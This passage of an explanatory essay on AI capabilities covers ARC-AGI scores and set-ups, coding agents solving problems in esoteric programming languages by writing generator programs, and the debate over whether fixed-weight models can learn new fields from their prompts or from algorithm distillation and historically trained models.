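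| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Contest winner (the ARChitects) | 53.5% | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7–87.5% | – | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | Contest winner (NVARC) | – | 24.0% | – | – |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 54.2% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
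| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Dec 2026 | Contest winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | – | 91.25% | – | – |

The contest entries ran offline on private puzzles, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. LeGris and others (2024) found that people solved an average of about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solvable by people without training.

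Costs vary widely. NVARC's system cost $0.20 per puzzle in 2025. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that running GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, through the games cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up and $19,000 with the adapter. Human testers received $115 for 90 minutes, or roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

The set-up can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than it scored without the adapter at the highest setting. OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3% in its own run with similar features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this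 kind but ruled out software made for the benchmark.

Astra's weights are the same in both set-ups, so the difference suggests that much of the information it uses about a game is in the text it writes while playing, and that it plays worse when it loses that text. A model that only had to recognise the game would probably be affected less by the loss, although it would still need a record of where everything was.

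### New rules or familiar kinds of puzzle

High scores on the ARC grid puzzles are weak evidence of a general ability to work out rules. Cognizant's researchers trained a transformer with only 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The same approach solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Practice on this family of puzzles evidently helps a lot on the first version, even though each puzzle has its own rule.

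Some larger models show a similar drop between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If it had learned to infer rules in general, we would expect a higher score on the third. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and long plans, which smaller models may be bad at.

The models that did well on the games all came out after the format was public. Even if the test games were unpublished, developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar ones, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. So outsiders can't check, as Voigt and colleagues could with their arithmetic programs, whether a kind of rule was rare in training or missing altogether.

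Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, comes closest to a test that separates the two explanations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, when it had hardly any evidence for them. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. In an earlier comparison, Opus 4.6 ran with software hand-built around a particular game, and scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

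The case for real inference is strongest for Astra, which Ning's comparison didn't cover. ARC Prize's replays show the model inventing a shorthand for each game. In one, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote software for a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added the rules of combat and modelled the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Methods for searching a maze are standard textbook material, but Astra had to work out the game's rules by playing.

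Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, welcomed these symbolic models of the games as a genuine advance. Marcus (2026) writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key question is how robust the ability is.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But Chollet's definition of efficiency takes into account everything a system has already experienced, while the score counts only the actions within a game. A person who had practised on thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer moves than a first-time player.

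The evidence still favours the view that the best fixed models can work out rules they were never given, at least when those rules combine familiar ideas. Astra finished nearly every unpublished game, which it probably could not have done without learning something from each one. But the rules are deliberately small. Ordinary people can discover them in a short session, and the same move always has the same effect, so inferring them is much easier than inventing an algorithm such as merge sort.

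ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will require new ideas as well as new uses of known ones, and plans to release it in early 2027. The first scores will be especially informative if the models tested finished training before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the format.

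## Writing programs in unfamiliar languages

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, which hide their rules, a programming language comes with a manual. The solver can read every rule at the start, and the difficulty is in building something with them. If a model can write correct programs in a language it has hardly ever seen, it can't be relying only on memorized programs in that language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and rarely use for real work.

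### Standard problems in strange languages

The benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 80 short problems in four levels of difficulty. The easiest include adding two whole numbers, and the hardest include counting the pairs in a list that are out of order. A program has to pass six tests to count as a solution. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm, but very little public code exists in them. Sharma and Chopra counted the projects tagged with each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

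| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer reads in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters are the variables | 11 |

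Python has about 340 times as many projects as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. AI developers also have little commercial reason to train their models on such languages.

A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by 1, `,` reads one character into it, and `.` prints it as a character. Anything between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is 0. One of the models began the addition problem with this program:

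```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second. The loop then subtracts 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0, and the last two commands move back to the first cell and print the sum. This is a sensible way to add, but the program adds character codes instead of the numbers in the input. Given "5 7", it reads the 5 and the space after it, which have the codes 53 and 32, and prints U, which has the code 85. A correct program has to assemble each number from its digits, handle minus signs, and convert the result back into digits.

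### Results from prompting alone

Sharma and Chopra put a manual for the language in the prompt and tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best result with any method ranged from 0% in Whitespace to 11.2%, or nine problems, in Befunge-98. All the problems solved in these languages were among the 20 easiest. The models did little better with eight attempts per problem than with one.

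Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training. But the examples listed in the paper are problems from the benchmark itself. If that list is right, a model could have solved three of the 80 problems in each language by copying solutions from the prompt, yet no model solved any in Whitespace. This suggests trouble typing Whitespace's invisible characters more than trouble learning from examples.

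Feedback from an interpreter, the software that runs the code, helped somewhat more. When the models could see the results of their failed programs and revise them up to five times, the number of problems GPT-5.4 solved rose from two to five in Brainfuck and from two to nine in Befunge-98. Adding a second model to criticise the code did not help further.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs, and its most common failure was wrong output, for example because the program operated on the wrong cell. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. In Whitespace, it added English text and other visible characters, which the interpreter rejected.

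Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to the amount of training data, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. Befunge-98, where the models did best, has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace, where they solved nothing. How awkward a language is to write probably matters at least as much as how rare it is. Even someone who knows Brainfuck perfectly would find it laborious to add two multi-digit numbers in it. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't stop current AI, which has solved olympiad mathematics problems, but those problems are difficult in a different way. They accept that only a controlled experiment with an invented language could settle the cause.

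Examples do seem to help when a language resembles a familiar one. *EsoLang-Bench* contrasts its result with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

### Letting the models run code

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to agents. They changed the set-up in several ways:

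- Agents could run their programs as often as they liked, on inputs they made up themselves.
- They could also edit files and run code in ordinary languages such as Python.
- Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next.
- It had three graded submissions per problem and learned only how its program did on the six hidden tests. In the first study, the feedback had included the test inputs and the expected outputs.
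- The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved in its first session. In two repeat sessions, the number solved never varied by more than two.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
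| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

All six models score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects. They differ far more in their ability to program in an unfamiliar language.

Both studies tested GPT-5.4, so its weak results in the first one did not reflect a limit of the model. It is less clear which change improved its results. An interpreter alone was evidently not enough, because the March project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reports that agents with interpreters reached only 13.8% in Brainfuck. The language notes also differed. A sample Shakespeare program in the first paper contains the line "You are 72", which the notes in the second study list as invalid.

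### A program that writes the program

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing code directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated it. This approach is called metaprogramming, and the instructions did not suggest it. If the generated code failed, the agents corrected the Python program and generated the code again.

A very small generator for Brainfuck might look like this:

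```
position = 0

def go(cell):
    global position
    step = cell - position
    position = cell
    return ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step

def add(source, target):
    return go(source) + "[-" + go(target) + "+" + go(source) + "]"
```

At the start of a program, `add(5, 2)` produces `>>>>>[-<<<+>>>]`, which adds cell 5 to cell 2. The model no longer has to count arrows, because Python tracks the position. The model can then use `add` to build longer operations, such as adding two numbers digit by digit with a carry.

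In the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth problem, which was to add two whole numbers. It had written its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, none longer than 115 characters. For the fourth, it first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracks the position, assigns cells to named values and stores numbers as decimal digits with a sign. The library generated a program of 24,500 characters that passed all six tests, and Opus kept using the library for the problems that followed.

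The paper also prints excerpts from a session with looser rules, which give a different account. Opus read the addition problem and immediately wrote, "Let me write a Python BF generator to handle this and future problems." Its first generator gave each number a single cell, which can't hold more than 255, and the resulting program passed two of the six tests. The second generator used decimal digits and succeeded. As in the other account, the final program had 24,500 characters, so both may describe the same run. If so, Opus came up with the generator without first failing to write the program by hand, but got it right only after the first version failed tests.

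### What the generator contributes

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by forbidding the models to use them. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Python was not essential. With generators in JavaScript and Rust, GPT-5.4 still solved 77 and 79 problems respectively, and Opus solved 63 and 55.

Comparing scores with and without the ban probably overstates the effect of the generators, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line. Only 20 of the problems are in the easiest group, so GPT-5.4 must have solved at least nine harder ones under the ban by writing Brainfuck directly. It had solved none of the harder problems in the first study, so unlimited test runs and saved files seem to have helped a good deal even without generators.

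The evidence about Whitespace is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues write on the project's web page that agents solved the Whitespace problems without a generator and that the ban barely affected them. But an appendix to the paper describes an 84-line generator that Opus built for Whitespace before attempting the first problem.

Being able to run code helped only some of the models. When researchers raised the limit on test runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom in both. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, so it didn't succeed simply by writing more. Error messages help a model that has a workable plan to correct, but the weaker models mostly kept patching their code by hand.

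Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker models lacked the idea of a generator or the ability to build one by giving them two forms of help. The first was written advice drawn from Opus's session, which was to write a generator, store numbers as decimal digits, test many kinds of input, and correct the generator instead of its output. With this advice, Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 5 to 8. The second form added working helper code for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solved problems. With it, Sonnet solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, while Haiku solved only 7.

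So Sonnet's main weakness was in construction. With suppressed algorithms, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that a good description was often enough for a model to write the program. A likely reason for the difference is that a Brainfuck generator has many parts that all have to be right. The helper code also handled reading, adding and printing long numbers, which is most of what these problems require. Sonnet's 64 therefore shows that it could use the method, but gives little evidence of whether it could have developed it.

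### Adaptation or translation

Sharma and colleagues interpret the results as adaptation. With its weights fixed, an agent worked out a method during the session, built tools for it, found their faults by testing them, and used them on later problems. A 24,500-character Brainfuck program for adding signed numbers is very unlikely to be a blend of similar programs from the training data. The agents also solved one problem after another with the same tools, which looks more like following a procedure than making lucky guesses.

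A sceptic can argue that the agents only translated unfamiliar tasks into familiar ones. A program that turns one language into another is a compiler, a standard topic in computer science. Adding digit by digit with a carry is school arithmetic, and the 80 problems are beginners' exercises and textbook algorithms. On this view, the agents succeeded because they found a way to do the hard part in Python, for which they had an enormous amount of training data. Performance dropped sharply when Sharma and colleagues banned generators, which supports this view.

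But the results in the Shakespeare language are difficult for the sceptic to explain, because the agents mostly wrote the plays directly. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems, although the language has only 11 tagged projects. It may still have planned each solution in familiar terms, since a line such as "Open your heart" (print this character's number) does the same job as an ordinary command. Even so, translating this way requires applying new rules correctly across a whole program.

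The result therefore suggests that a model can write a correct program without many similar programs in its training data. Every ingredient of the solution may still have to be familiar. Opus combined known ideas to suit an awkward language, and neither study required an algorithm that the models had not already seen in another language.

### Languages missing from the data

The five languages are rare in the training data but not absent from it. All date from 2003 or earlier, so their manuals and many sample programs have been online for a long time. Sharma and colleagues do not claim the languages were new to the models, and leave a test with an invented language to future work.

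It is hard to show that any public language is absent from a model's training data. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested newer models on Form, a rare language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, none of them wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks, and the paper concludes that Form hardly appears in their training data. But on 32 other tasks, closer to ordinary symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% without documentation. A model can't guess the commands of a language it has never seen, so GLM-5.3 must have learned some Form in training.

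Very recent languages are a partial solution. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) introduces tests for two of them, Gleam and MoonBit, which are probably rare in models' training data. But both share much of their structure with mainstream languages, so a model can draw on its training in those.

CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses a language invented for the test and kept off the internet. A model gets no manual, only a list of valid symbols, one example program with its output, and a problem such as printing the Fibonacci sequence. It can run up to 50 programs to work out how the language behaves, and it scores more points the sooner it solves the problem. The creator checks that the program calculates its answer, since a model could work out the numbers itself and write a program that only prints them.

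Of the first 16 models that CaseysEvals tested, nine solved only a sixth of the problems. The easiest of the six tasks, which requires only pattern matching, makes up exactly that share. This is weak evidence about current models, because the test began in 2025 and allowed no other tools, so a model could not write a generator in Python. It also combines discovering the rules with using them. An invented language with a full manual, given to agents with the tools that Opus had, would separate the two. (For the model trained on pre-1931 text, even Python was a new language.)

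The existing problems are now too easy for the strongest agents, since GPT-5.4 missed only one of 320. Sharma and Chopra planned to add private problems every six months from November 2026, along with a hidden set of tests that may include newly created languages.

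## Learning a new field from text in the prompt

The manual for an esoteric programming language describes a few commands in terms any programmer knows. A textbook on a new science is harder to use because it explains many concepts through other new concepts. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in March 2026 that a language model with fixed weights can't learn such a field from its prompt, no matter how long the prompt is or how much the model writes to itself. He grants that models are very good at using concepts from their training data, but claims that new concepts have to get into the weights before a model can build on them.

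### Imitating something that learns

Byrnes starts with programs that clearly learn, such as the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari video games in 2013. It begins with random weights and plays badly. As it plays, an update rule keeps changing the weights to improve its predictions of which moves will earn points. After millions of updates, it plays well without having been shown any examples of good play.

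Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move in the first million steps of this process, then freeze its weights and let it continue by itself, with its own moves as further input. The real network would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies that don't appear in the first million. Byrnes expects that the transformer would not, even if its context had room for every move.

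Byrnes explains this using the idea of a hypothesis space, the set of all procedures that a training method could produce. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the deep Q network and its update rule, so enough evidence would lead the learner to it. Training a transformer searches only among the things that a transformer with fixed weights can do. Byrnes thinks these don't include running a different large learning algorithm for millions of steps, so training produces whichever transformer imitates the deep Q network most closely.

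To do better, the transformer would have to keep the other network's changing weights in its own activations or in written text. Writing out a million weights once takes at least a million tokens, and the update rule keeps changing them. Byrnes accepts that a transformer with unlimited room to write could still do this in principle, but he considers that irrelevant in practice. He argues that the only realistic way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it with weights that actually change.

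He accepts that a transformer can learn small amounts at inference time, because attention layers can imitate a few steps of gradient descent. A model can also write like someone who has just spent a month studying introductory category theory. But he thinks it can't imitate that month of learning in a way that would work for a field nobody has written about.

The experiments on linear rules count against the broadest version of this argument. Transformers trained on enough such rules learned a general method for fitting new ones, so their hypothesis space contains some learning algorithms. But those algorithms are tiny compared with a deep Q network. For example, everything least squares learns about a rule with 20 inputs fits into 20 coefficients.

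One respondent objected that ten years ago, the argument would have seemed to show that no transformer could do programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, since the expert has to learn an unfamiliar codebase along the way. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of non-stop reading, could do those jobs without learning anything new. That may be true, but the same answer could be given for almost any task a transformer succeeds at, so a real test needs a field whose concepts are certain to be missing from the training data.

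### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes proposes such a test as a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training text, then train a model on what remains. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the prompt and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail and that it couldn't develop the field further.

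Linear algebra suits the purpose because its concepts build on one another. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the list (1, 1) into (3, 3), because 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result is three times the original list, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of this matrix. You can't understand eigenvectors without knowing how a matrix acts on a list, and later chapters use eigenvectors to define further concepts.

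Each of these steps uses up layers in a single forward pass, and Byrnes expects a model to run out of layers long before it reaches the advanced chapters. The next pass uses the same weights, so the model understands the textbook no better than before.

A person studying the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week might make sense in the sixth. Byrnes adds that sending her finished notes back to her earlier self would save little time, because she would still have to learn the concepts. He thinks the model would fail even with the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, the 19th-century mathematicians who developed much of the field.

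Nobody has run this experiment, so Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. People who do very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and models have more trouble with large private codebases full of unusual conventions. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits the weaker view that models learn less well from a prompt than from training. He also cites mathematicians' reports that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks, but this point should be reexamined after the mathematical discoveries of later 2026.

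### Explanations that a model writes for itself

The most detailed reply to Byrnes is that written reasoning removes the limit on successive steps, as it does when a model tracks shuffled cups. Suppose the model reads the chapter on matrices and writes one sentence explaining what a matrix does. Because the sentence is simple, the early layers can process it quickly in later passes, and the activations at its final full stop can hold a compact version of the concept. The software keeps these activations in memory, so the model can use them for later tokens without processing the textbook again. The respondent concludes that stored activations can serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

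Byrnes answers that anything the model writes is just more text. Linear algebra textbooks already explain in simple sentences what a matrix does. If they don't help, he sees no reason why the model's own sentences would. He treats the textbooks and the model's writing as one longer textbook, and doubts that any textbook could explain eigenvectors within a single forward pass to a model with no linear algebra in its weights.

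He is right that storing activations adds no depth by itself, because what the software stores for layer 10 never reflects more than about ten layers of processing. But a model doesn't have to understand everything within one pass. Suppose someone asks it whether (1, −1) is also an eigenvector of the matrix above. It could write:

1. An eigenvector is a list that the matrix turns into a multiple of itself.
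2. To apply the matrix, multiply each row by the list, entry by entry, and add up the results.
3. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1.
4. The second row gives 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.
5. The result is (1, −1), which is one times the original list, so the answer is yes.

Each line needs only a definition from the book or some arithmetic. No single pass has to grasp the whole concept.

Byrnes would probably say that this is following instructions without understanding them, as he does about transformers that imitate a Turing machine. His objection is stronger for questions where the model has to decide what to try, such as which theorem might be true. Replacing each concept with its definition then takes a lot of computation. If every concept is defined using two concepts from the level below, a concept ten levels up expands into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 basic ones. Mathematicians avoid this expansion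 because, after enough practice, they can think of an eigenvector as a single familiar object.

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to build something similar from text. The respondent suggests rewarding the model for writing explanations that its early layers can use, such as analogies to things it already knows. The model could also learn to notice when an explanation hasn't helped and try another. The respondent concedes that current models are bad at this, that pretraining may not produce the skill, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to get it.

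*When Memories Get Good* describes how such training might work. A model would write notes for its later use and be rewarded for how useful they turn out to be, with a penalty for length to stop the notes from outgrowing the context. The proposal predicts, but does not test, that this would make the model better at both writing and understanding notes, though the notes might become too dense for people to read. GPT-6 Astra already made good use of its own shorthand in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that shorthand described games with a few simple rules, which is much easier than summarising a field in which each concept depends on several others.

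Some readers found Byrnes more convincing. One argued that human learning involves a very long series of changes, each building on the last, and that fitting it into about ten steps of new concept formation would be extremely inefficient. This reader also asked whether it would help to let the first layer read the last layer's activations from the previous token, so that results could return to the bottom of the stack without first being turned into words.

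This disagreement depends on whether a given model can produce explanations good enough for its own early layers, and whether any practical amount of training would teach it to. Those are empirical questions, and the theorems about successive steps don't settle them. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra is also empirical, though he supports it with an argument about architecture.

### Learning a solution or learning how to learn

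Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and others introduced in 2022, seems to contradict Byrnes directly. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and recorded its whole history on each, from its first attempts to skilled performance. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of this history. With its weights fixed, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks of the same kind. It appeared to have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm that it could run in its activations.

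Critics reply that the training and test tasks were too similar and too simple. In one set of tasks, an agent had to find an invisible goal in a small room. A transformer could learn to search the room systematically and then keep returning to the square that gave a reward. Its score would rise over time, but it would only be applying a fixed solution that works for every such room. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game and then doing it yourself in two. You have learned the opponent's weak point from your friend, but you haven't become any better at learning new games.

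Byrnes proposes a test of whether a transformer has learned how to learn or has only learned the solutions its teacher found. Researchers would record the teacher learning a single game, stopping well before it has finished improving. They would then train a transformer on this record, freeze its weights and let it keep playing. If it has only learned the teacher's solutions, its score should level off near the best play in the record. If it has learned how to learn, it should keep improving, as the teacher would have. Byrnes thinks the experiment would be easy to run, and finds it suspicious that the papers he read don't report it.

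A high score would be ambiguous, because teachers make random moves to explore, and a student that always picks the most likely move could beat the recorded scores just by leaving out the mistakes. Sustained improvement, or strategies that the teacher hadn't yet found, would be more convincing. A failure would also be ambiguous, because the student has to handle a longer history than any in its training, and transformers often fail on longer inputs for unrelated reasons.

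A defender of this research pointed Byrnes to a successor called GLA, whose training data all come from one task. Its developers disguised the task by scrambling the inputs and reassigning the actions in many ways, so that memorising one solution would not be enough. One graph shows the student far ahead of its teacher after the same number of attempts, and the defender first took this as proof that the student had surpassed the teacher. Byrnes suspected that the training data also included the teacher's later, better attempts, which the graph does not show. The defender agreed that they probably did and withdrew the claim. There was still some evidence that GLA could transfer its skill to quite different tasks, but Byrnes found it unconvincing because the baselines were weak.

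Another successor, OmniRL, was trained on many randomly generated worlds. It improved with practice on standard test tasks that weren't in its training, although good agents trained specifically for those tasks did at least as well. This better answers the complaint that test tasks resemble training tasks. But OmniRL works only where situations and actions come from fixed lists, and its results don't show whether it would keep improving beyond the best play in its training.

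The closest thing to Byrnes's test is a small experiment that another respondent programmed with AI help. It used an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from step to step, and trained it to imitate UCB, an algorithm for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. At step t, UCB picks the machine with the highest value of

mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where mᵢ is the average payout of machine i so far and nᵢ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The second term favours machines that it has rarely tried. After 50 plays, a machine with 40 plays and an average of 0.6 scores about 1.04, while one with 10 plays and an average of 0.4 scores about 1.28, so UCB tries the second machine next.

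The training data covered only 50 steps, but the network, with its weights fixed, kept learning correctly up to step 100. So a network can imitate a learning algorithm beyond the length of its training examples. However, UCB only has to remember two numbers for each machine, while a deep Q network stores what it has learned in all its weights. The network's success with UCB fits the experiments on linear rules but doesn't test Byrnes's claim about large, open-ended learners.

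### Models trained only on old text

Removing linear algebra from modern text would be very difficult, because physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning all use it. Training a model only on old text excludes any field invented later. Linear algebra is too old for this approach, since Cayley was writing about matrices in the 1850s. For a model whose text stops in 1930, suitable fields would be computer programming or information theory, which dates from 1948.

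The Python test of talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, comes closest to testing whether a model can learn a new field from its prompt. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of models of various sizes. The two models in each pair had the same design, but one was trained on old text and the other on web text. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on web text, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. However, the prompts gave sample functions without explaining programming, which is different from teaching a field with a textbook. The best-known success, turning an encoder into a decoder, also requires knowing that subtraction undoes addition, which schoolbooks already explained in 1930.

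Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and hoped that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a feature in *Nature*. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, writing plausible physics in the style of the period without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

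This is a harder task than Byrnes's, since the model had to invent the theory instead of reading about it. The model's success is also hard to judge, because a reader who knows quantum theory will easily recognise it in a phrase about independent pulses. That phrase may come more from old books than from the observations in the prompt, since Newton had already described light as a stream of particles. Hla also gave the model a version of Einstein's elevator thought experiment, an important step towards general relativity, so the prompt already contained part of the discovery.

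*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough that the AI system hasn't seen. The system would receive a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough, which it could use for training and consult again during the test. Choosing the target in advance makes it harder to present a lucky phrase as a discovery.

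It also matters whether a model can state a general law. 张 describes work from July 2026 by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. The model learned something about them, but it produced a different, faulty law of gravity for each system.

Above all, the existing models are weak. Luo and colleagues, who trained their own model on text up to 1913, compared several on multiple-choice questions in school science. Most questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25% right. The table lists Hla's model as GPT-1900, the name Luo and colleagues use.

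| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some questions may assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that does no better than chance on the harder school questions was unlikely to derive relativity, so its failure is weak evidence about transformers in general.

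Old models don't even have a clear advantage in knowledge of their own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie's base model came first when models were scored by the probabilities they gave to possible answers. But in a comparison with the latest models, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

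Part of the problem is that software has to transcribe old books from scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on this raw text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. There is also less text. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens and talkie had 260 billion. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In April 2026 they knew of no historical model larger than talkie and hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer. *Chronologic* was still testing the 13-billion-weight version of talkie in September, and no larger one seems to have appeared by early December.

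Leaks from later text matter most if a model succeeds. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. According to 张, the 1930 model can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Modern ideas can also enter when developers teach a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and the smaller version afterwards talked in lists, like a modern web article. To prevent such effects, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if all its words, apart from basic ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1914.

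Testing Byrnes's claim with these models would also be hard in practice. TypewriterLM can read at most 8,192 tokens at once, roughly 6,000 words, so one chapter of a textbook might fill its whole context. The test would also need a modern twin that had learned the field in training. If the twin couldn't answer the difficult questions either, and at present sizes it probably couldn't, the old model's failure wouldn't be evidence that models can't learn a field from a prompt. A success could still refute Byrnes's claim if leaks were ruled out, because he predicts that it won't happen at any size.

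### Moving the text into the weights

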